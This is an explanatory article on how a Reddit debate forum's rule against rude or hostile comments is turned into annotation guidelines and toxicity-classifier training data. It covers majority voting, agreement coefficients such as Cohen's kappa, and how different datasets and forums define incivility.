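# How annotation guidelines define rudeness and hostility in online debate, and how this shapes toxicity data

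## How a forum rule becomes labelled data

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts and comments may stay on a website. On large sites, people share that work with classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a category or a score. Developers train a classifier for rude comments on labelled examples rather than giving it a definition of rudeness. They collect thousands of comments labelled, for example, "breaks the rule" or "does not break the rule", and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The labels come from annotators, who follow written instructions called an annotation guideline. Many annotators are crowdworkers, whom researchers pay per task through a site such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk.

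Perspective API takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. Jigsaw also added crowdworkers' toxicity labels to Civil Comments, a corpus of about two million reader comments posted on some 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Much of the research on hostile comments relies on Perspective or Civil Comments. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) count 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

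The concept of toxicity is meant to apply to any website, but individual forums have narrower rules. Researchers can see in unusual detail how one forum's rule became labelled data.

### r/ChangeMyView and its rules

r/ChangeMyView is a debate forum on Reddit, a site that consists of many separate forums ("subreddits"), each under its own volunteer moderators. Kal Turnbull, then 17, founded it in 2013. Users post an opinion that they accept may be flawed, and commenters try to change their minds. A user whose view has shifted awards the commenter a "delta", and a leaderboard tracks who has earned the most. Offensive opinions are allowed as long as the poster is open to persuasion, so the moderators cannot simply remove whatever gives offence.

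Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, list five rules for comments. In outline:

- Rule 1: a direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question.
- Rule 2: do not be rude or hostile to other users.
- Rule 3: do not accuse others of arguing in bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view.
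- Rule 4: award a delta, with an explanation, when a comment has changed your view, and use deltas for nothing else.
- Rule 5: contribute something meaningful, and not only a link, a joke or a word of agreement.

In The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019), a moderator called enforcement of Rule 2 the lynchpin of the forum. At that time, users who broke the rules faced a three-day ban, and repeat offenders risked a permanent one.

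Enforcement usually begins with a report. Any user can report a comment anonymously, typically by picking the rule it seems to break. The comment then enters a queue that only moderators can see, and one of them removes or approves it. Moderators also remove some unreported comments. Between late July and mid-October 2021, Koshy and colleagues collected nearly every comment on the forum, about 441,000, together with the reports and the moderators' actions. They had asked 20 subreddits for this kind of access, and only r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything the study needed.

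### From rule to classifier

A user of r/ChangeMyView called another user a Marxist, and someone reported the comment under Rule 2. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of a system that predicts which reported comments a moderation team would disagree about, included it among 200 test comments. A moderator from another forum who was trying out the system could not decide the case, because some people would not mind the label and others would take it as an insult.

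The wording of Rule 2 does not settle it either. Community rules are short, and much of what moderators know comes from past cases and conversations with one another, which someone who has only the text lacks. Koshy and colleagues review interview studies that describe moderation teams revising their guidelines after particular incidents and new moderators learning the norms with little formal instruction. In the 2023 study, members of r/ChangeMyView applied the written rules to real comments, and the results led Koshy and colleagues to suggest that the rules may not have one clear reading.

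Researchers then turn the rule into an annotation guideline. r/ChangeMyView's detailed guidance on Rule 2 is far too long for a crowdworker with a twenty-minute task, and *Venire* condenses it into four points. These cover whom the rule protects, passive-aggression, comments that are only partly hostile, and the need for personal judgement. The cuts are mostly exceptions and precedents. None of the four points deals with political labels, so an annotator who meets the Marxist comment has to reason from general wording, and two careful annotators can reach different answers. The forum's moderators wrote the full guidance, but the researchers chose what to keep.

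At the labelling stage, 34 crowdworkers applied the condensed guideline. For each comment, they saw the text, the comment it answered and the post at the top of the thread, with pseudonyms in place of usernames. They marked whether the comment violated Rule 2, and the form did not record any doubt they had. They also did not see the rest of the thread, which might contain facts that decide the case. For example, "Marxist" is hardly an insult to someone who called themselves a Marxist earlier in the thread.

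Jigsaw's annotators could rate a comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). When they rated a reply, they could not see the comment it answered, according to the description of Civil Comments from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In an experiment summarised on Jigsaw's *Research* page, the surrounding conversation made some posts seem more toxic and others less, and a significant subset of labels could flip when annotators lacked it.

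The next step is to merge the votes. *Venire* collected ten labels for each test comment. Suppose six of the ten crowdworkers judged that the Marxist comment broke Rule 2 and four judged that it did not. The majority label would be "breaks Rule 2", the same as if all ten had agreed, and it would not show how close the vote was or who dissented.

The loss can be large. In the same study, Koshy and colleagues used an older dataset by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, in which five raters scored each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. The team counted "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. Of the individual ratings, 29% were toxic, but after majority voting only 21% of the comments were labelled toxic. Raters had split three to two on about 30% of the comments.

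Dataset builders can avoid some of this by publishing how annotators voted. Civil Comments gives the fraction of annotators who called each comment toxic, but researchers often reduce this fraction to a single label. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for instance, labels 448,000 of the comments as toxic or not by majority vote.

In the last step, a classifier is trained on texts and labels but not the reasons for the labels, and it will use whatever regularity predicts the label. Borkan and colleagues warn that machine learning systems often learn the simplest association available. If most of the training comments that contain "Marxist" happened to be insults, a classifier could penalize the word itself. Length limits can also cause errors. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so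 it could miss a hostile sentence at the end of three polite paragraphs, which is enough for removal under a rule like Rule 2.

### Moderators, crowdworkers and language models

Labels for rude comments come from three main sources, and they do not record the same thing.

A moderator decision records an act of enforcement, made with the forum's authority by someone who knows its past cases. Most decisions are made by one person, because moderators rarely revisit old cases. Koshy and colleagues add that moderators choose which cases in the queue to handle, so a log may overstate how predictable their decisions would be on the cases they skipped. A moderator may also approve a comment despite seeing a violation. Moderators of r/ChangeMyView tend to give a warning before they remove anything under Rule 4, so a log that holds only removals and approvals would count many of those comments as acceptable.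 Comments that nobody reported and no moderator acted on have no decision, so a researcher who counts them as polite is assuming that they are.

Crowdworkers' labels record how people outside the forum read a comment under a given set of instructions. A label's meaning depends on whether the workers were told to apply a rule or give their own reaction. Researchers can assign comments at random and buy several labels for each, which moderation logs seldom offer. But in the *Venire* training set, each of the 3,280 comments has a label from only one crowdworker, a deliberate imitation of a moderation log.

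A large language model can also do the labelling. The researcher puts the guideline and the comment into a prompt, and the model returns a label within seconds. That label records the output of one model under one prompt, and no annotator has read the comment. If ten runs give the same answer, the model is consistent, but ten readers might still disagree. Researchers use models because they can label comments at scale, as simpler classifiers already could. Jigsaw offers a set of 100,000 Wikipedia comments that people labelled for personal attacks, with ten annotations per comment, and another of about 95 million comments labelled by machine. Machine labelling can become circular. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective supplied labels, filtered the text used to train language models and then graded the resulting models, an arrangement that rewarded Perspective's errors instead of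 catching them.

### Agreement coefficients

The share of comments that two annotators label the same way overstates how consistent they are, because they would agree on some comments even if they labelled at random. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is for two annotators.

Suppose that annotators A and B label 100 comments, with this result:

| | B: breaks the rule | B: does not | Total |
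|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks the rule | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. For chance agreement, keep each annotator's overall habits and suppose that the labels fall independently of the comments. Each says "breaks the rule" 30% of the time, so both would say it together in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of cases. Both would say "does not" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the part of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the annotators actually covered:

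kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

The same raw agreement can produce a very different kappa when rule-breaking is rare. Suppose A and B agree that only 2 comments break the rule and 78 do not, and again split on 20, ten each way. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but each now labels 88% of the comments as not breaking the rule, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the share of hostile comments is similar in both.

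Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, who need not be the same people for every comment. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on each comment, averaged over all comments, and chance agreement is calculated from the pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when labels are missing and with ordered scales, where a disagreement between "toxic" and "very toxic" can count as smaller than one between "not toxic" and "very toxic". For the 100 comments in the table, all three coefficients are between 0.52 and 0.53.

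Real moderation data can show similar values. In an audit by Elizabeth Lucas and colleagues, cited by Koshy and colleagues, moderators reviewed comments from a large discussion forum. The moderators disagreed on 23% of the 222 comments that had two labels, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46.

An agreement coefficient such as 0.46 does not show why annotators disagreed. They may have clicked through the task without reading, in which case they will also tend to fail on easy comments and contradict themselves when they see the same comment again. Or the rule may be vague, in which case disagreements should cluster around certain kinds of comment, such as those using political labels, and decrease once the guideline addresses them. But annotators can also read attentively, understand the rule in the same way and still differ over whether "Marxist" is an insult. A researcher who mistakes this for carelessness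 and drops the annotators who are most often outvoted will raise the coefficient but discard a real difference of opinion.

### Measuring a classifier

Four terms describe how well a classifier's output matches the labels:

- Accuracy is the share of all comments on which the classifier's output and the label coincide.
- Recall is the share of comments labelled as rule-breaking that the classifier flags.
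- A false positive is a comment that the classifier flags although its label is "acceptable".
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen rule-breaking comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ordering.

Accuracy is misleading when hostile comments are rare. Of the 1.8 million Civil Comments that Borkan and colleagues describe, 8% are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate with a recall of zero. Recall and false positives depend on the threshold, the score above which a comment is flagged. A lower threshold catches more hostile comments but usually flags more harmless ones too. Researchers like to report AUROC because it does not depend on any threshold.

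For Rule 2, the *Venire* classifier had an accuracy of 0.77 against the crowdworkers' majority labels, a recall of 0.88 and an AUROC of 0.85. About a quarter of the comments it flagged were false positives. In all of these figures, the majority label counts as correct. If six of the ten annotators decided that the Marxist comment broke the rule, a classifier that didn't flag it would be marked wrong, even though the other four annotators hadn't flagged it either.

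## What counts as rude or hostile

Rule 2 depends on the words "rude" and "hostile", which people use loosely. One commenter may curse a political party without insulting anyone in the conversation, while another may politely propose that some group of citizens should lose the right to vote. Scholars, forum moderators and dataset builders treat such comments differently, so a comment's label depends partly on whose definition the annotators used.

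### Impoliteness and incivility

Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, argued that researchers should separate incivility from rudeness, although in everyday speech "uncivil" is just a formal word for "rude". Politeness is etiquette, whereas civility is respect for democratic traditions and for other people's place in them. Rude and heated argument can be good for democracy, and too much politeness can be bad for it, because people who keep strictly to good manners look for safe topics and offer token agreement. Someone who cuts off another driver on the highway is rude but does no lasting damage to the common good. A rude exchange becomes uncivil when, for example, it includes an attack on a participant's social group.

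Two coders applied the distinction to 268 messages from political newsgroups, an early kind of online forum. They marked a message as uncivil if they answered yes to any of three questions:

- Does the writer threaten democracy, for example by proposing to overthrow a democratic government by force?
- Does the writer stereotype someone by attaching a group label to them?
- Does the writer threaten other people's rights, such as the freedom to speak?

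They marked a message as impolite if it contained name-calling ("weirdo", "traitor"), aspersions ("reckless", "un-American"), a synonym for "lie", hyperbole, a refusal to cooperate, a disparaging word for what someone had said, or vulgarity. Sarcasm and shouting in capitals also counted. Most of this list comes from earlier research on manners in the US Congress. They needed only one instance to apply either mark, reasoning that a single offence can be more serious than ten or twenty others.

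Even a mild group label could count as a stereotype, and the coding questions give "liberal" as an example. Calling another user a Marxist would therefore probably be uncivil under this scheme, even in a friendly tone. The coders would have noted separately whether the writer meant to offend.

The coders found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14%). In total, 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, so only 17 were both. A filter that caught only the impolite messages would have missed 21 of the 38 uncivil ones. Papacharissi reports a reliability of 0.91 for incivility, but on an index that assumes coders agree by chance half the time on a yes-or-no question. When only 14% of messages are uncivil, two coders who use the label equally often would agree by chance about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this, would be about 0.65 for the same raw agreement, which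 is respectable but less impressive.

Ten years later, Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains used a similar list of acts in *Online and Uncivil?* but called all of them incivility. Their coding scheme has five forms:

- name-calling, which disparages a person or a group
- aspersion, which disparages an idea, a plan or a way of behaving
- an accusation of lying
- vulgarity
- a pejorative remark about how someone communicates

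The University of Utah's *Are You Guilty of Posting Rude Comments to Online News Sites?* (2014) describes how a team analysed more than 6,400 comments on the *Arizona Daily Star* website. The team looked for an unnecessarily disrespectful tone towards the forum, its participants or its topics, so a sneer at a tax policy and a sneer at another reader both count. More than one in five comments contained some incivility, most often name-calling.

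Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* also uses "incivility" for tone, and uses "intolerance" for the threats to democracy and to people's rights that concerned Papacharissi. A comment is uncivil if removing a particular feature, such as a swear word or an insult, would make it civil without changing its substance. Intolerance lies in the substance and includes violent threats, racism and attempts to deny people their liberties, however the writer phrases them.

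Researchers define incivility differently, so they would classify the comments "You're an idiot" and "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote" in different ways. The second is Rossini's own example of an intolerant position. Papacharissi would call the insult only impolite and the remark about voting only uncivil. Coe, Kenski and Rains would count the insult as uncivil but not the remark about voting. Rossini would call the insult uncivil and the remark about voting civil but intolerant. A researcher who downloads a dataset with an "incivility" column can't tell from the name which of these comments it should contain.

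Rossini's two coders found little overlap between uncivil and intolerant comments. They read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, posted on news sites and on the Facebook page of a large news portal. They classed 37.8% of the comments as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. About one in nine uncivil comments was also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. The odds of incivility were about 1.3 times as high in comments that expressed disagreement, and people who gave reasons for their opinions were more likely to be uncivil than people who gave none.

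Rossini concludes that rudeness is compatible with real political discussion. The results support this for the people who posted, but a sample of comments can't include readers who didn't comment because a thread was rude. The figures also depend on moderation. The portal had no good tools for moderating its Facebook page, but the news sites moderated strictly, so moderators had probably removed some of the worst comments there before anyone could code them.

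Later researchers have kept the distinction between impoliteness and intolerance. Rega et al. (2023), in *Incivility in Online Discussion*, examine the two separately, and *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* presents 13,000 political tweets that crowdworkers labelled for impolite style and intolerant substance. For most datasets of hostile comments, researchers have drawn the distinction less carefully.

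### The text and scope of Rule 2

Rule 2 is about manners and is narrower than any of these schemes. It bans being rude or hostile to other users. The forum's public text, which Koshy and colleagues reproduce in their 2023 study, adds that moderators will remove a hostile comment however good the rest of it is, that users cannot excuse their hostility by saying the other person started it, and that users should report hostile comments instead of responding to them. Its example of a violation begins "You're kind of a tool."

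In the guideline that Koshy and colleagues wrote for crowdworkers in *Venire*, Rule 2 protects only other users of the forum. A commenter may express a broadly offensive view, or insult a public figure, an institution or a general category of people, without breaking the rule. The exception is a group insult that is clearly aimed at another commenter. For example, "People who wear glasses are stupid" breaks the rule if it is a reply to someone who has mentioned wearing glasses, but not if nobody in the thread has mentioned glasses.

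An annotator therefore has to read the comment above before judging a group insult. The crowdworkers in *Venire* could do this, but the annotators of Civil Comments could not. The exception also requires the insult to be aimed at a participant, and belonging to the insulted group is not enough. If a user writes that religious people are stupid, the guideline treats the remark as an insult to a general category unless it is clearly meant for one of the believers in the thread, even though it may well offend many of them. Papacharissi's definition of incivility would cover the remark if one of the participants belonged to the group.

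A comment that Rule 2 allows may still break other rules. Reddit's site-wide policies also apply, so moderators may have to remove an extreme attack on a group even though Rule 2 does not cover it. Rule 3 prohibits accusations of bad faith, such as "You're clearly not interested in hearing the other side", which many people would call hostile. If a researcher takes only Rule 2 removals as examples of hostility, most of these accusations will be either missing from the data or labelled "acceptable".

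The guideline is more lenient towards criticism of an argument than of a person, but only up to a point, and calling an argument "moronic" probably goes too far. It also covers excessive passive-aggression.

One hostile sentence can be enough to get a three-paragraph comment removed. Under the public text, moderators "will" remove such a comment, while crowdworkers read in the condensed guideline that it "can be considered for removal". Removal takes down the good paragraphs too, but a single removal has mild consequences for the user. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a public warning, which the user can appeal. A moderator usually replies with the reason, and users typically face a ban only after a third removal. In a dataset, however, the label applies to the whole comment and not just to the hostile sentence.

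Under the forum's public text, a user who answers an insult with an insult breaks Rule 2, and so does the user who started it. The condensed guideline omits this point. When someone snapped back at an abusive comment, crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether the abuse excused the reply, and the 34 of them probably did not all decide the same way.

The forum protects its users but not the people they target outside the conversation, because its purpose is to change minds and the views most in need of changing are often repellent. If someone posts that women should not serve in the army, removing the post would prevent anyone from arguing against it, but calling the poster a pig would probably make them stop listening. The forum therefore allows the view but not the insult. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the moderators do not delete comments for their topic or content as long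 as the comments follow the rules.

This policy has an obvious drawback, which affects some users more than others. A woman in the army who reads the post must reply politely or not at all, even though the poster has said something worse about her than she is allowed to say back. In Rossini's terms, Rule 2 removes incivility but allows intolerance, the more harmful of the two. However, Rossini argues that intolerance does most harm where nobody contests it. On r/ChangeMyView, Rule 1 requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it or ask a question, so an intolerant post will not go unanswered for long.

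That defence applies better to posts than to comments, because no rule requires anyone to challenge an offensive remark made halfway down a thread. Rossini's evidence on this point is also mixed, since the statistical model showed no significant relationship between intolerance and disagreement. It is unclear how much the forum's insistence on debate makes up for what Rule 2 allows.

### Civility rules on other sites

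Most communities on Reddit have a rule about respect for others. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits between 2018 and 2023 and sorted them with a language model. On average over that period, 72% of the communities had a rule about respect. Only rules against spam and low-quality content were more common, at 75%. Rules about respect included bans on hate speech and harassment as well as requests to be nice.

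*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) tracks the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Harassment and civility rules were the second most common category, after rules against off-topic and low-effort posts, and these two categories were also the least often revised. The study groups subreddits into seven types by their rules. Subreddits of the "Basic Civility" type usually have a rule against harassment and few others. When subreddits change type, they most often move to this one.

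Communities can still interpret the same rule differently, though. The civility rules in the study range from legalistic prohibitions to "Rule 1: don't be a dick". Subreddits on similar topics tended to copy each other's rules about content but not their rules about behaviour, and Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that harassment rules need adjusting to each community. Sorting the rules also takes some judgement. When three people categorised a sample, their agreement was 0.65 (Fleiss' kappa).

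The differences are easier to see outside Reddit, where some sites explain their rules at length. Wikipedia's policy on personal attacks protects fellow editors, much as Rule 2 protects fellow users, and its best-known advice is to comment on content, not on the contributor. The policy also lists some cases that Rule 2 leaves open, such as using a person's affiliations to dismiss or discredit their views. Answering an argument with "You would think that, you're a Marxist" would therefore break Wikipedia's policy, but the moderator who encountered the Marxist comment in *Venire* had no such example to go by.

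The Motte, a debate forum for people with very different beliefs, has a similar purpose to r/ChangeMyView, but its *Rules* require more. Users must be kind to one another in all circumstances and, "to a lesser but non-zero extent", to third parties. A post that amounts to "Look at Congressman Jones being a jerk" is not acceptable, but a user may report that Jones is suspected of taking bribes or explain what is wrong with Jones's employment law. This example comes from a rule against holding up bad behaviour to discredit a group. The rule is mainly meant to keep discussion useful, but it still makes attacking politicians much riskier than it is under r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2.

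On The Motte, as on r/ChangeMyView, users may not break the rules just because someone else broke them first. The forum's reasoning is that people overestimate the offence others give them and underestimate the offence they give, so if everyone treats others as they have been treated, each reply will be a little worse than the last. The forum also has a test for hostile phrasing: if a reasonable reader would find a remark antagonistic, and the writer could have made it much less so without losing the core meaning, the writer probably should have. The moderators admit that their rules are very subjective and that each of them judges comments a little differently.

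Metabunk's *Politeness Policy* has a simpler test: "If someone perceives something as rude, then it is impolite." It does not matter whether the remark is true. The policy also warns that any kind of label for people shuts down honest conversation, so calling someone a "Marxist" would be a mistake there even if the person was one. The test spares moderators from working out what the writer meant, but it also lets one touchy reader make almost any comment impolite. Unlike r/ChangeMyView, Metabunk can also edit a post that breaks the policy, so less is lost when a single sentence is at fault.

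News sites often protect a wider range of people. The *Guardian*'s community standards prohibit personal attacks on authors, other users or any individual. The *Guardian* may therefore remove a comment that calls a senator a crook, while r/ChangeMyView may leave it up. A newspaper has more at stake than a volunteer-run debate forum because it wants to protect the journalists whose articles appear above the comments and may have to answer for libel.

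### The wording of four datasets

Dataset builders face the same choices as the people who write forum rules, but they usually have to fit the result into a question that a crowdworker can answer in seconds. Four datasets are widely known, or especially close to debate:

- **Wikipedia personal attacks.** Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon, in *Ex Machina*, in 2017, asked annotators whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. Annotators who thought so ticked its target: the recipient ("you suck"), a third party ("Bob sucks"), someone in a reported or quoted attack, or another kind.
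- **Jigsaw's toxicity scale.** A "toxic" comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make the annotator leave a discussion or give up on sharing a perspective. A "very toxic" comment is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to have that effect.
- **The Unhealthy Comments Corpus.** Ilan Price and colleagues released about 44,000 reader comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* in 2020. Annotators answered several questions about each, including whether it was "needlessly hostile".
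- **The appropriateness corpus.** Timon Ziegenbein and colleagues, in *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, in 2023, had annotators judge 2,191 arguments. An argument can be inappropriate because its emotions are deceptive or too intense, because the writer isn't serious or open to other views, or because readers cannot follow it.

The datasets differ first in whom they protect. Rule 2 protects users of one forum. The Wikipedia question protects anybody, but its tick boxes separate attacks on the recipient from attacks on a third party, so a researcher who wants something closer to Rule 2 can keep only the attacks on recipients. Neither Jigsaw's scale nor the hostility question specifies a target. On Jigsaw's scale, a comment about an absent politician, an ethnic group or the person being answered can be toxic if it would drive the reader away. The appropriateness corpus is the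 furthest from Rule 2 because it protects the debate more than any person in it, so an argument that makes no sense can be inappropriate even if it insults nobody.

Whether guidelines count incivility toward people outside the conversation can change a large share of the labels. In Papacharissi's newsgroups, two-thirds of the incivility had a target of this kind, such as a political leader or an ethnic group. If those proportions held on r/ChangeMyView, moderators applying Rule 2 would leave most of the incivility up, while annotators whose guidelines protected everyone would label it hostile. The newsgroup sample is small and old, so the exact share will differ elsewhere. But people who argue about politics often insult politicians, so anyone labeling political comments has to decide whether those insults count.

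Guidelines also differ in whether annotators judge the wording, the writer's intent or the effect on a reader. Name-calling and vulgarity are mostly matters of wording, and annotators can often find them without knowing anything about the writer. Annotators have to judge intent when they decide under Rule 2 whether a group insult is "clearly aimed" at someone, and when they answer another question in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, about whether a comment is meant to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll other users. They cannot observe intent and have to guess it from the text, perhaps with the help of the comment above.

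Annotators using Jigsaw's scale rate a comment by its effect on them. Someone who has spent years in online arguments may be unlikely to leave a discussion over anything short of a threat, while a newcomer might leave at the first sneer, so both can answer honestly and give the same comment different labels. Metabunk's policy has the same feature. The Motte uses a "reasonable reader" standard instead, which obliges moderators to set aside some of their own sensitivity but doesn't specify how sensitive a reasonable reader is.

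The threshold varies too. Under Rule 2, plain rudeness is enough, but passive-aggression has to be excessive. Jigsaw's definition also requires that a rude comment be likely to make people leave, so a mildly rude one may not count as "toxic". In the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, "needlessly" sets a different kind of threshold, because it implies that some hostility is necessary, or at least justified. If a user answers a racist comment with "You should be ashamed of yourself, you bigot," an annotator may well think the hostility was called for and answer no. The same reply violates Rule 2, which doesn't accept the other user's behaviour as an excuse.

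Coe, Kenski and Rains use a similar word, "unnecessarily", in their definition, and The Motte tells users to be no more antagonistic than their argument requires. To apply any of the three standards, the person judging has to imagine a politer version of the comment and decide whether it would have served the same purpose. This is fairly easy for "That's wrong, you moron", but much harder when the hostility is part of the point, as in a comment that accuses a politician of cruelty.

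Finally, the definitions differ in how much of a comment has to be offensive. Wikipedia annotators judge whether a comment "contains" an attack, so one is enough. One rude or hostile sentence is also enough to break Rule 2. Jigsaw's annotators rate the comment as a whole, so they may overlook a jab at the end of three thoughtful paragraphs. Annotators may do the same when they rate overall hostility or appropriateness. The difference hardly matters for short comments, which may be only one sentence long, but it could decide the label for the long comments typical of r/ChangeMyView.

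### Four comments under four definitions

The table applies four of the definitions to four comments, each a reply to another user. "Impoliteness" refers to the 2004 newsgroup scheme. A verdict is "stated" if the guideline or question names that comment or kind of comment, and "inferred" if it has to be worked out from general wording.

| Comment | Rule 2 | Impoliteness | Wikipedia personal attack | Jigsaw toxicity |
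|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot" | Violation (stated) | Impolite (stated) | Attack (stated) | Toxic (inferred) |
| "That argument is moronic" | Probably a violation (stated) | Impolite (inferred) | Probably no attack (inferred) | Probably toxic (inferred) |
| "Senator X is a crook" | No violation (stated) | Impolite (stated) | Attack (stated) | Unclear (inferred) |
| "Did you read past the headline?" | Unclear (inferred) | Impolite if sarcastic (inferred) | Probably no attack (inferred) | Probably not toxic (inferred) |

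"You're an idiot" counts as rude or hostile under all of these definitions. It is the Rule 2 guideline's example of a rude comment, it is plain name-calling, and it differs little from "you suck". Jigsaw's definition contains no examples, but it would be hard to argue that the comment is neither rude nor disrespectful. Agreement between datasets on such comments is weak evidence that their definitions match.

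The comment "That argument is moronic" can count as rude without counting as a personal attack. The Rule 2 guideline covers the word "moronic" specifically, but qualifies its judgment with "probably". Coe, Kenski and Rains would classify the comment as an aspersion, and the newsgroup coders had a similar category. The Wikipedia question is about personal attacks, so annotators who read "personal" literally will answer no, while those who think the comment implies that the person is a moron will answer yes.

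"Senator X is a crook" clearly falls outside Rule 2, which does not cover insults to public figures, but it is clearly an attack under the guideline that gives "Bob sucks" as an example of attacking a third party. The newsgroup coders would have marked the comment as impolite and recorded that its target was absent. Under Jigsaw's definition, the answer depends on the reader, since a supporter of the senator may find the comment disrespectful enough to leave the discussion, while an opponent may simply think it is true.

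If a developer trained a classifier on the Wikipedia labels and used it to enforce Rule 2, it would flag insults to senators, which count as attacks under those labels but do not break Rule 2. Adding more Wikipedia comments would not help, because the annotators made no mistake. The developer would have to use the tick boxes to separate attacks on recipients from attacks on third parties, or collect new labels.

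No guideline directly settles whether "Did you read past the headline?" is rude. It could be a sincere question to someone who missed a detail, but most people who have been asked it will remember it as an insult. The nearest example in the Rule 2 guideline is the claim that another user "lacks reading comprehension abilities", which counts as excessive passive-aggression. The question is milder, so the annotator has to decide whether it is excessive.

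The guidelines state seven of the sixteen verdicts, and the other nine are inferred, including all four in the Jigsaw column. More examples would not entirely solve this, because even a guideline that lists "moronic" as rude cannot specify whether a particular annotator would leave the discussion after reading it.

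## Criticising an argument and attacking a person

People post on r/ChangeMyView to have their arguments criticised, so its moderators cannot treat all criticism as hostility. The guideline that crowdworkers received in *Venire* allows "That argument is bad" but not "You are bad". Calling an argument "moronic" probably still breaks the rule, even though it mentions no person.

### Why "moronic" is an exception

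Crowdworkers received no reason for the exception, but the forum's full guidance, as it stood at the start of 2021, contains one. Arguments have no intelligence, so only the person making an argument can be a moron. A user may therefore call an argument fallacious or incorrect, but not stupid. The reasoning depends on three premises:

- An argument has an author.
- Some words for arguments imply a judgement of the author.
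- Readers hear the implication.

If all of these are true, someone who calls an argument moronic has insulted its author.

The user who posts an argument is not always its author. Commenters on r/ChangeMyView may play devil's advocate, and they often repeat arguments from elsewhere. If a user calls a senator's argument moronic, the implied insult is to the senator, whom Rule 2 does not protect.

The moderators overstate the claim about implication. Calling something "a stupid mistake" doesn't imply that the person who made it is stupid, since clever people make stupid mistakes too. Even "fallacious" implies that the author reasoned badly, so it differs from "moronic" in degree. A fallacy is an error in one argument, which the author can correct, while "moronic" suggests a lasting defect and identifies no error. The moderators' reasoning also doesn't explain why "Your argument is garbage"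 sounds rude, since garbage is not a mental trait. Perhaps open contempt is enough to make a remark hostile, whether the subject of the sentence is the argument or the person.

The exception therefore depends mostly on how readers take the word. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) provide a little evidence on this in *Before Name-calling*. They asked crowdworkers to mark the words that made a removed comment an attack on a person. The marked passages included "Your second paragraph is fairly idiotic". Passages like this, which call what someone said idiotic, made up 2.6% of those marked, so at least some readers take them as insults to the author.

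Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, once had a "Be Nice" policy, which the owner of a personal website borrowed for the site's *Comment Policy*. Under this policy, users must focus on the post and not the person. The definition of name-calling relies on readers' feelings, as it includes terms that "feel personal even when they're applied to posts", such as "lazy", "ignorant" or "whiny".

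A moderator applying this policy does not need to decide whether a post can literally be lazy. The examples are much milder than "moronic", so the policy is probably stricter than Rule 2. Programmers asking for help lose little if nobody is allowed to call their questions lazy. In a debate, "That's an ignorant argument" might be a clumsy way to point out that the argument leaves out important evidence, although the critic could name the evidence instead. Like Metabunk's policy, this one depends on how sensitive the reader is.

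### Four hard cases

One practice comment in *Venire* calls another user's statements about dating "pretty misogynistic". The forum's moderators left it up. Koshy and colleagues told crowdworkers that the case was borderline, but that "misogynistic" referred to the user's arguments, not the user. The full guidance makes the same distinction, allowing "That viewpoint is racist" but not "You are a racist".

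Treating "misogynistic" differently from "moronic" is awkward, because calling a statement misogynistic also suggests something about the person who made it. The best defence of the distinction is that "misogynistic" describes the content of a statement, so two users can examine the words and argue about whether they show contempt for women. "Moronic" only adds contempt to what "wrong" would convey. Banning "misogynistic" would also make some of a forum's most important debates very difficult.

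The practice comment ends by saying that the other user's statements show "how gross the incel mindset is". Incels are members of an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of a partner. The sentence insults a group and hints that the other user belongs to it, but the explanation for crowdworkers is only about the word "misogynistic". Someone who learned the rule from this example would not know whether the last sentence was harmless or the moderators had overlooked it.

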